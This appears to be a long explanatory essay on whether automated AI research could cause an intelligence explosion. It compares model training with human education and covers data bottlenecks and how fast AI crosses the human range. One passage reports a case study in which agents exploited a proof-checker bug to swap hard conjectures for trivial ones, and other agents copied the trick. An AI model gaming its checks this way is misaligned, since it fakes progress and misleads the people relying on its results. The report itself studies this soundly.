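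Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad. If they are right, adding AI workers will produce many more experiments without a matching increase in important discoveries.

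Company researchers may know more because they see new systems first. But they work for firms that benefit from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join such firms. Academics are not neutral either. Some told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation.

The study can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 (about 14%) took part, ten of them recruited through recommendations and professional contacts. One researcher identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for several of the comparisons. Field and colleagues also defined an intelligence explosion in the interviews partly as "exponential growth in AI capabilities". In Ord's terms, that could mean growth at a steady rate, so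 people who accepted the idea weren't necessarily predicting acceleration.

A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) warned governments to prepare for such an explosion. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The last three signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

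GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* makes an argument similar to Forethought's. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to the paper's summary, "preliminary evidence" suggests that the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks, compressing years of progress into months or less.

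*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the paper nevertheless describes an explosion as far from certain. The paper acknowledges that limited computing power, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent much of what it describes. Eth and Davidson are among its 22 authors, so it isn't independent confirmation of their estimates. Still, it shows that several senior people at AI companies take the possibility of acceleration seriously enough to ask for government oversight, including ways to pause the research if it speeds up too much.

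## Does an AI system need schooling? Training compared with raising an expert

Whatever the returns to research, each round of self-improvement takes at least as long as training a new model to competence. If that took nearly as long as a human education, improvement would be slow. Developers train models in stages that resemble an upbringing, but they finish training a leading model in months, using more text than a person would encounter in hundreds of lifetimes.

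In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model predicts each next word in a huge collection of text. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right words more likely. In the next stage, *post-training*, the model learns from example answers, human ratings and simulated tasks. A natural comparison is to liken pretraining to childhood and post-training to school and practice.

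| | Raising a human expert | Training a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | About 30 years | Months for the main training run |
| Words heard or read | Under 100 million by age 13 | Hundreds of billions to trillions |
| Computation | Roughly 10^24 operations in 30 years | Roughly 5 × 10^26 operations |
| Feedback on each attempt | Often an explanation of what went wrong | Often a single score at the end |
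| Cost of a second expert | Another education | The running costs of another copy |
| Learning on the job | Lasting, often from a few examples | Mostly lost when the task ends |

### What children hear and what models read

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, or 100 billion to a trillion words. At 7 million words a year, a child would take about 143,000 years to hear a trillion. This range is probably low for current models, because it comes from a 2023 competition, and Meta's Llama 2 had already trained on trillions of words by then.

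The BabyLM Challenge tests whether better methods can improve *sample efficiency*, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and the organisers test its grammar and understanding of language. The winning entries in the first round scored higher on these tests than Llama 2. A model can therefore learn a good deal about language from about as many words as a child encounters, but that doesn't make it a useful general assistant. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) note in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that it is hard to get models of this size to pick up a new task from examples in a prompt.

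Entrants have also tried something like schooling. Many in the first round gave their models a curriculum, such as simple text followed by harder text. Most of these attempts failed, though some brought modest gains. A later round allowed models to learn by interacting with a teacher model, but none of those entries beat the best models without a teacher. Adding pictures didn't help either.

*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes training a small model on dialogue and then rewarding it for suitable replies. Its best version scored 56% on a grammar test where guessing gives about 50%, while the baseline model scored 72%. But it beat the baseline, 36% to 28%, at keeping track of things as a text describes changes to them.

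These were small models, and few teams tried interaction, so the results may not carry over to large models. Still, the results count against the idea that every learner needs what a child needs. They may also help explain why models need so much text. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) points out that children benefit from constant interaction with other speakers, while models complete texts and then learn from an artificial reward. If current methods gain little from interaction with a teacher, models need more text to make up for it.

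The gap extends beyond language. Lappin (2026) reviews research on reasoning and planning in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* and concludes that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising.

### Childhood or evolution?

A newborn's brain is the product of a very long evolution, whereas a new neural network starts with random numbers. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the OpenAI co-founder said that pretraining is an attempt to do the job of both childhood and evolution, though he didn't think it matched either very well. He said a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but understands it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes a model makes.

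Sutskever also thought evolution might provide something that text doesn't. He recalled reading about a person who lost all emotion after brain damage. The person could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever tentatively suggested that emotions give people a built-in sense of whether things are going well. He thought a model might get this from pretraining, but wasn't sure.

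Evolution and pretraining pass on different things. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarises a conversation in which Patel argued that evolution compresses everything into 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it passes on a way of learning rather than knowledge. (The human genome's 3 billion or so letters would fit into less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his point.) The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy agreed that DNA contains learning algorithms, but replied that developers aren't trying to build animals.

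If pretraining gives a model some of what evolution gives a child, comparing its trillions of words with a child's 100 million exaggerates how inefficiently the model learns. But this explains only part of the gap, because pretraining mostly supplies knowledge. Evolution also made children efficient learners, and the model's counterpart to that is its learning procedure, which human researchers design before pretraining. This matters for self-improvement because each model trained from scratch has to repeat the pretraining, while a better learning procedure would make all later training more efficient.

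### Practice with one mark at the end

After pretraining, models practise in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. The model attempts each task many times, and the training program makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. This is probably the closest match between training a model and raising an expert, because deliberate practice also consists of repeated attempts with feedback.

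The feedback is much poorer, though. Sutskever explained that a model may take thousands of steps, or even hundreds of thousands, before it produces an answer. In the simplest form of this training, every step gets the same score as the final answer, whether the step was good or bad. A *value function*, which estimates partway through how well an attempt is going, could provide earlier feedback. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever expected value functions to make training more efficient, but thought that developers could get the same results without them, only more slowly.

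Machines make up for poor feedback with a huge number of attempts. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a training run in which AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program took three days, so it learned extremely quickly even though it learned very little from each game. This works only if attempts take little time and computing power and a computer can score them. In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy gave a similar reason for the rapid progress in programming: code either passes its tests or doesn't, while good writing is much harder to judge.

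Practice also seems to transfer less well in models than in people. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. He couldn't say what the second student has that models lack.

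Human graders are the nearest thing to teachers in AI training. They compare two answers to the same question, and a separate model learns to predict which one people would prefer. That model can then score far more answers than people could read. A good teacher would also explain what was wrong with the worse answer, but a simple preference doesn't include an explanation.

Developers can also end up teaching to the test. Sutskever suspected that researchers look at well-known benchmarks when deciding which training environments to build. This, together with poor generalisation, could explain why models do so much better in tests than in real work. A developer who saw only the test scores would then overestimate how much the next model could contribute to research.

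### More computation than a lifetime

Children don't seem to owe their sample efficiency to greater computing power. Carlsmith investigated how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, and thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to suffice. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person who becomes an expert at 30 has used roughly

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

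Epoch AI estimates that the training run for xAI's Grok 4, the largest for which it has a figure, took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations, 500 times as many.

The comparison is very uncertain. Carlsmith considered 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible for matching the brain, which would mean that Grok 4 used between 5 and 50,000 times as much computation as a person does in 30 years. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. At that rate, the 30-year total would be 10^30 operations, 2,000 times what Grok 4 used.

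If the central estimate is right, why don't models learn as efficiently as people? One reason is that developers use much of their extra computing power to process more data instead of making models learn more from each example. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* explains that larger models also need more training data. Training computation is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so a developer with 100 times as much computing power might build a better model by making it ten times as large and training it on ten times as much text.

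A child may use more computation per word than a model does. Carlsmith's central estimate implies that a child's brain performs about 4 × 10^23 operations by the age of 13, or 4 × 10^15 for each of 100 million words. If Grok 4 had used all its training computation on ten trillion words (an illustrative number), it would have used 5 × 10^13 per word, about 80 times less. However, most of the computation in a child's brain goes to things other than processing words.

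Training on the same text repeatedly would increase the computation per word. The BabyLM organisers found in 2024 that entries with more computation tended to do better, and they now limit training to about ten passes because children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times. Choshen and colleagues add that, by some estimates, BabyLM entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child has. These entries therefore get about as many words as a child but probably less computation, while commercial models get more of both, so neither shows what a model could learn with a child's resources.

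The other reason is software. Carlsmith's estimates are for hardware that would be sufficient "given the right software", and he stresses that creating that software might be very hard. The 10^24 operations also leave out the evolution that produced the brain's way of learning. Developers could have more computing power than a brain without knowing how to use it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 used a record amount of pretraining data, but most people didn't think it was markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

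### Why training takes months and not years

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost $490 million, though it warns that the company statements behind these figures are vague. With 100,000 chips, that would take about 100 days. Doubling the chips would ideally halve the time, but doubling a child's teachers doesn't halve the years of schooling.

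Competition also limits how long a training run should last. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date could start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate *g*, a run of length *L* achieves an amount proportional to

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms have recently improved by a factor of 3 per year, and the amount of computing power a dollar buys by a factor of 1.35. That makes *g* equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4 per year, so the best length is 8.6 months. Training times have been growing by about 40% a year, and Epoch AI expects leading models to reach this limit around 2027.

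Eth and Davidson point out that rapid progress would favour shorter training runs. By the same formula, the best length would fall to about one month if AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast.

### One education, a thousand experts

A thousand human experts need a thousand educations. At 30 years each, they take 30,000 years of growing up and learning between them, and anyone who wants one more expert has to wait another 30 years. A thousand copies of a model need one training run and enough chips to run them. The cost per copy is

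training cost ÷ number of copies + running cost of each copy

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Divided among a thousand copies, that is $490,000 each, which is no cheaper than a human education, but divided among a million copies it is $490 each.

This leaves out the cost of the experiments that led to the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing power for research and development in 2025. If a company spent that much to create one model, the cost per copy would be $9 million for a thousand copies and $9,000 for a million. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. At those rates, work that costs $100 this year might cost between 11 cents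 and $11 next year.

The biggest difference between training an AI system and raising a human expert is that the trained system can be copied. Training delays each new generation, but once it is over, the copies can form an entire workforce. They share the same blind spots, so they need additional training or information before they are as varied as a thousand human experts.

### Learning after graduation

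People keep getting better at a job after they finish their education. Current models mostly lack this ability, which is known as *continual learning* (*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* calls it online learning). A model usually loses what it learned during a task when the task ends. It can leave itself notes, but notes preserve facts better than skills.

Within a task, models can often follow a new procedure after seeing only a few examples in the prompt, which is known as *in-context learning*. Forethought considers this already much more sample-efficient and flexible than training from scratch, though it still has big weaknesses. Forethought expects it to work better if models can build up a store of internal "thoughts" instead of relying on a list of words.

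Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its cars. But the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Backlist's *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* objects that the gap measures "the wrong loop". A fairer test of job learning would compare the teenager's 20 hours with the number of examples a fully trained model needs to learn a new task.

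Letting models study their own work may not be enough. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy* gives model collapse as a reason why language models can't learn the way people do. A model that trains on its own output tends to produce less and less varied output. A person who thinks over the day's mistakes doesn't normally have this problem.

### Who writes the lessons?

Training material used to consist mostly of text that people had written for other purposes. As models have improved, developers have had to commission more of it. Forethought reports that data companies such as Scale AI have moved from large crowds of workers to qualified experts. OpenAI's "Project Mercury" reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for use as AI training material. Start-ups such as Mechanize turn real software into training environments where a model has to rebuild all or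 part of the program. According to Transformer, AI companies' yearly spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars within two years, compared with tens of billions for computing power. By some guesses, generating data takes around 20% of the computing power these companies use.

AI already produces part of this material. In mathematics, a model can write problems, attempt them many times and keep only the solutions that pass a check. If it solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The next model can train on that solution and learn to find it more reliably.

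Developers also use *distillation*, in which one model trains on the outputs of another. A smaller, cheaper model can gain much of a large model's ability this way without repeating all the original training. Warstadt and colleagues report strong results for BabyLM entries that learned from a trained teacher model. The 2026 rules allow this only if the teacher's training words count towards the student's limit, since the student would otherwise benefit from text that wasn't counted. Transformer reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly training models on its outputs. Distillation can replace years of research for a company with a weaker model, but the company with the best model has no stronger one to learn from.

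Much of the work still depends on people. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI developers. He told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits the work. His company trains models to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Designing the training tasks takes specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warned that anyone who tries to go faster will "just produce slop".

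AI can't yet replace such experts in every field, because some automatic checkers would let too many wrong answers into the training material. Suppose a model gets a hard task right in 1% of attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker will accept 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so more than four-fifths of the resulting training material will be wrong. A mathematical proof checker makes almost no such errors, but an automatic judge of research plans might make many.

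### Could a shortage of data slow the loop?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that the need for data will slow any intelligence explosion, Transformer reported in July 2026. AI research involves many skills besides programming, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous data centres. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Reed argues that better sample efficiency can't solve this, because no method can learn from data that doesn't exist.

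Companies could create the data, but Reed expects that to take a long time. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, developers would need months of recordings to start, the first attempt would fail, and they would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. Together, such delays could add several years to the takeoff. Reed also argued in an earlier essay, *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence.

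Long projects are particularly hard to train models for. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that developers lack suitable data for teaching models to reason reliably over projects that last months, and criticises the scenario *AI 2027* for overlooking this. Collecting 10,000 complete records of three-month projects would take 2,500 years of human work. Companies have already finished many such projects, but they usually keep the final product and some messages rather than the reasoning and wrong turns along the way.

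Forethought's reply in September 2026 accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. The two sides therefore partly agree about the period before the loop closes, but they disagree about what happens afterwards. Forethought expects automated researchers to develop a much more sample-efficient way of learning, after which AI would need no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from in each one.

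Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at finding such new approaches. A method they developed on digital tasks also might not work elsewhere. Forethought answers that learning methods transfer much better than what a particular model has learned. A network that plays chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can learn both. That example is not very strong, because both games have fixed rules and an undisputed winner. The transformer, a network design developed for text, is a better example. It also turned out to work for images, sound and robot control, though each use still needed plenty of its own data.

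Forethought also describes two ways in which data would slow the loop after AI takes over research. The first is a "paradigm tax". Models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If AI invents a new method, that material won't exist, and a few papers by the AI won't replace it. AI could therefore fall behind human researchers again on the techniques it had just invented, until it wrote enough material or learned to manage with less. The second arises because developers currently improve their data by drawing on the best human work. To go beyond that level, AI would have to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer.

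Forethought thinks these problems would slow each step but wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the total time. In the simple growth model with *r* = 2, the first three doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months. If missing data made each of them 50% longer, they would take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, so each doubling would still be shorter than the one before.

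That holds only if the handicap stays the same. If it grew by half with each doubling, because every advance made suitable lessons harder to create, the three doublings would take 18, 19 and 20 months, so progress would slow. Forethought argues that losing the supply of human examples makes every later step harder by roughly the same amount. This is plausible for software that a computer can test, but less so for year-long research projects, where checking whether a lesson was any good may take another year.

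## How long the step from human-level to superhuman takes

Missing data and slow feedback would matter most if AI had a long way to go between matching an ordinary researcher and surpassing the best one. That distance depends on how widely human ability varies. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion, explains that this variation also matters outside AI research, because it determines how much time people have between AI able to affect the economy and AI able to threaten human survival.

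### Is Einstein close to the village idiot?

*My Childhood Role Model* contrasts the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, with a wider one that also includes mice, chimpanzees and minds far beyond any human. On the wider scale, the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point. As in his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky treats people as minor variations on one design, and chimpanzee brains as much more different. He also thinks there is a lot of room above Einstein, because evolution fitted human brains for hunting and for arguing over the meat. When Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw a diagram of the wider scale at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

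The diagram compares brain designs. It implies that AI will pass quickly from one level to the other only if similar designs take similar effort to build. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, therefore distinguishes how well people perform from how hard it is to build a machine that performs as well.

AI Impacts thinks the range of human performance is wide. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. For the low end of the range, *Stupider Than You Realize* (Hanson, 2009) cites a 1992 survey of American adults. In it, 7% couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and 26% couldn't tick the "Please Call"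 box on a message slip when given a description of a phone call. Some respondents may have read English badly or not tried very hard, but the results suggest that educated people overestimate what an average person can do.

Similar designs can also perform very differently. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies are built in nearly the same way. But AI Impacts warns that we can learn little from this variation about how hard it would be to improve on the best humans. Breaking a random part of a machine is much more likely to make it worse than adding a random part is to make it better. Similarly, harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if brains were very hard to improve.

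Brain anatomy and test scores therefore can't settle how long AI needs to cross the range. Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated the time between AI that seems like a village idiot and AI that seems like Einstein. He can accept this without giving up his claim about the space above Einstein.

### How long AI took in games and image recognition

Tasks where AI has already crossed the range of human performance give more direct evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) has the most detailed history. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) is a similar history, Korzekwa (2020) covers the computer game StarCraft, and AI Impacts (2020) gives a figure for image recognition. The dates for draughts come from AI Impacts' page on the human range.

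| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of a beginner (1957) | Higher rating than any human (2006) | 49 |
| Draughts | Could challenge a respectable amateur (1952) | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | 42 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Superhuman (2017) | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner (1998) | High professional level (2018) | About 20 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | Person without training in the task | Person with training | 3 |

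These times depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, but AI Impacts doesn't count this as the end of the range, because winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall. It uses 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2902 and Kasparov, the top-rated human, had 2851. Counting Deep Blue's victory would shorten the time to cross the range to 40 years. The start date is also uncertain, because it comes from a diagram with no source.

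Progress in Go looked sudden to anyone who followed only the games against professionals. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that programs went from never having beaten a professional to overwhelming the world champion in six months, but had already spent about twenty years improving from below the level of children.

The three years for image recognition have the opposite problem, because they cover the difference that training makes to a person, not the difference between a poor and an excellent observer. For some other tasks, we can't work out a crossing time. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, developers tested certain programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs reached the level of a beginner.

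Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they overtook the best human players. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best program had a rating of 3558. This is only weak evidence against acceleration by self-improving AI, because chess programs don't design their successors.

### Crossing time is width divided by speed

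Chess players use the Elo rating system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected share of the points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76%. The best human players are rated about 2,000 points above a beginner at 800, so the beginner would almost never beat them.

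A program that gains 50 points a year takes 40 years to cross a range of 2,000 points, while one that gains 500 points a year takes four. The slower program would also take four years if the range were only 200 points wide. A short crossing time therefore doesn't show that the range is narrow, since a program that improves fast enough can cross a wide range quickly.

The speed may also change on the way. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best rating in 1984 as 1631, so programs gained about 31 points a year before then and 58 a year from then until 2006. With a stronger effect, a program might start at 50 points a year and double its speed after every 400 points. It would need eight years for the first 400 points, then four years, two years, one year and six months. Crossing the whole range would take 15.5 years, but the final fifth, which contains all the experts,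 would take only half a year. This is the pattern to expect if AI contributes more to its own improvement as it gets better.

AI has recently improved much faster than chess programs did in their early decades. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, human test-takers averaged 60%. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, so AI overtook the average test-taker within nine months. These scores don't show whether AI also passed the best people, because 60% is only an average.

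Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capabilities. The best fit for those three was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. At that faster rate, the crossing in the 40-year example would take 13 to 20 years. But the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

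Hanson has another reason to expect many small steps. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most innovation consists of lots of little improvements, and that even big ideas need many smaller ones to make them work. He gave the example of locomotives, where no single jump accounts for much of the improvement in the best models since about 1800. He granted that AlphaGo was a fairly big jump, but thought there had been comparable ones over the previous 70 years. Hanson also thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long. He could still be right about small steps, because AI can take them very quickly.

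### Learning without a better teacher

AI can learn by imitation up to the level of the best humans. A model becomes more capable as it gets better at predicting what an expert would write or do next. Beyond that level, no human examples show what a better answer looks like, so the model needs some other way to tell better answers from worse ones.

AlphaZero improved itself to a superhuman level in board games. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated which side was winning. Before each move, the program used those suggestions to look ahead through many possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then changed the network to suggest the better move straight away, so the next search started from better suggestions and found even better moves. Playing against itself gave the program an opponent that was always about equally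 strong, and the rules determined who had won. According to AI Impacts, AlphaZero's creators put its chess rating at just under 3500 in 2017, about 600 points above the highest human rating.

AlphaGo Zero trained for only three days, but the field had needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman Go. People spent most of those years finding the right method and waiting for better hardware. If today's training methods can already carry AI past human researchers, the step from human-level to superhuman could take no longer than a training run. If AI needs new methods along the way, somebody has to discover them first, and the decades of work on Go are a better guide to how long the step would take.

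*From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of recursive improvement by analogy with human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes an AI system's code, design or hardware. "Memetic" improvement adds reusable products of thought, such as proofs, software and solved problems, which later systems can look up or train on. "Cooperative" improvement comes from dividing work among specialists and reinvesting what this saves. AlphaZero relied only on the memetic kind, because it learned from its own games but didn't invent its learning method or change its design. In people, genetic change has been slow and most improvement has come from culture, but developers can change an AI system's design quickly.

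Language models can now go beyond human examples in some fields. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. *From AGI to ASI* reports that it found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to circuits for production chips. No human expert could have taught it those solutions. But people still chose the problems and wrote the tests, so AlphaEvolve is better evidence that AI can improve on known solutions than that it can decide what to work on.

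Software can quickly check a formal proof or measure how fast a program runs, but many fields have no such quick test. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a chemist for a reaction to finish. A chip designer has to manufacture a new chip before measuring it. Weather, economies and societies are too complex to simulate precisely over long periods. People may disagree about which work of art is better, and they may change their minds decades later. Some AI research is quick to test, such as making a piece of code faster, but a new training method for large models takes longer.

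A quick check can also be wrong. *From AGI to ASI* describes a 2026 case study in which agents proved increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems got difficult, one agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied this. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and boycotted the conference, but they had no power to stop the cheating. An improvement loop that used a checker like that would have rewarded the agents for getting better at cheating.

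Models trained on human writing may also be unable to form concepts that people don't already have. *From AGI to ASI* calls this the abstraction barrier. It considers it highly improbable that a modern model would arrive at general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. This test is a little unfair, since nobody alive before Newton could have done so either, and humanity needed centuries of observations to get there. In 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis suggested a fairer test, which is whether AI could discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. He thought the AI of the time clearly couldn't. If AI needs new concepts and has to test them against the physical world, the pace of experiments will limit its progress, however fast it thinks.

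### Four routes past human level, and how they could stall

*From AGI to ASI* also uses a much more demanding definition of superhuman than "better than Einstein". It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as AI that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a rough minimum, ASI would have to reliably beat a hypothetical team of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Someone who uses this definition can expect a long transition and still agree with Yudkowsky that AI will pass quickly from an ordinary person's ability to Einstein's.

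The report describes four routes from AGI to ASI, which developers can follow at the same time. The first is to keep scaling up computing power, data and models. Each year, hardware improves by about 1.5 times, investment grows 2.5 times and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives combined growth of about 11 times a year, which the report rounds down to ten. The second route is a new paradigm, such as a quite different network design, and is almost impossible to forecast.

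The third route is to organise many AI systems into companies, markets or research institutes. It could work even if no single system ever became smarter than a person. A developer who could afford to run 1,000 human-level systems could run a million three years later if that number grew tenfold each year. No one knows how much a million such systems could achieve together. According to the report, agents in today's groups are often specialists only in name, so the groups gain mostly from working in parallel.

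Recursive self-improvement, the fourth route, may "fizzle out relatively quickly", according to the report. One of the most plausible practical reasons it gives is that developers may be unable to produce good feedback and tests fast enough. People can compare an AI system's work with the best human work until the system surpasses it, but then they need another way to measure progress. The definition of ASI shows the difficulty, because it rests on a comparison that would require hiring tens of thousands of experts for ten years, which nobody is going to do. Another reason is that each round of improvement might need far more chips, energy or money than the last. AI researchers would also have to wait for factories to build better hardware.

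The report treats the growing difficulty of research as a less serious obstacle. Keeping up the historical growth in the power of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training and hiring them took decades, but if the computing power available to run AI systems that do research grew tenfold each year, the number of these systems could grow 18-fold in about 15 months. A shortage of researchers therefore looks like a minor obstacle, but this calculation leaves out the computing power needed for their experiments. The report doesn't settle how much each obstacle matters, so it doesn't support a confident forecast of either an explosion or a plateau.

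### From single tasks to research ability

AI took decades to cross the human range in chess and Go, and Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, thought this gave some reason to expect the same for research. If AI passes gradually through the human range in many narrow skills, at different times, its overall ability probably won't rise much faster than the individual skills do. She therefore expected general AI to need some time to get from minimum-wage work to AI research.

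Research requires many skills at once, though, so the same progress can look slow or fast. Suppose it takes ten skills, AI needs four years to cross the human range in each, and it enters the range in a new skill every two years. It surpasses people in the first skill after four years and in the last after 22. As long as people supply the missing skills, research speeds up gradually over the whole period. An AI system working alone would be only as good as its weakest skill, so it would stay below the human range for 18 years and then become better than any human within four. Crossing times for single tasks don't show how far apart in time AI reaches different skills, which matters most in this example.

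*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that people who talk about an intelligence explosion assume that we can rank minds in a single order. Chess ratings rank chess players this way, but an AI system that writes excellent code and chooses poor research questions has no obvious position between the village idiot and Einstein.

Grace herself gave reasons why general AI might move faster than game programs, including that human-like thinking might benefit more from extra hardware. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points for each doubling of hardware. For people, she used a correlation of about a third between brain size and intelligence. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so doubling it is a change of about seven standard deviations, which would correspond to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. She converted this to 300 Elo points using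 an estimate from Levitt's *Genius in Chess* that she described as unjustified. On those numbers, a brain-like system would cross 2,000 points in about seven doublings of hardware, while a chess program would need between 33 and 67. The estimate is very fragile because it extends a modest correlation among ordinary people to a brain far larger than anyone has. Grace called such correlations problematic but suggestive.

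AI Impacts also acknowledges that past crossing times are less informative if AI improves in a new way, such as by improving itself. The width of the human range may be useful even then. If the best researchers are ten times as productive as the weakest in their laboratory, as in the 1957 study, the gap is only about 3.3 doublings of output. AI that doubled its research output every year would close the gap in about 40 months, and AI that doubled it every four months would take about 13. But AI could produce ten times as many results just by running more copies, without ever having an idea as good as the best researcher's.

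Games have long performance records because each game ends with a result. Nobody has a comparable record of beginners, typical researchers and leading scientists taking the same test of their ability to choose a good research question.

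## What has been measured inside AI laboratories

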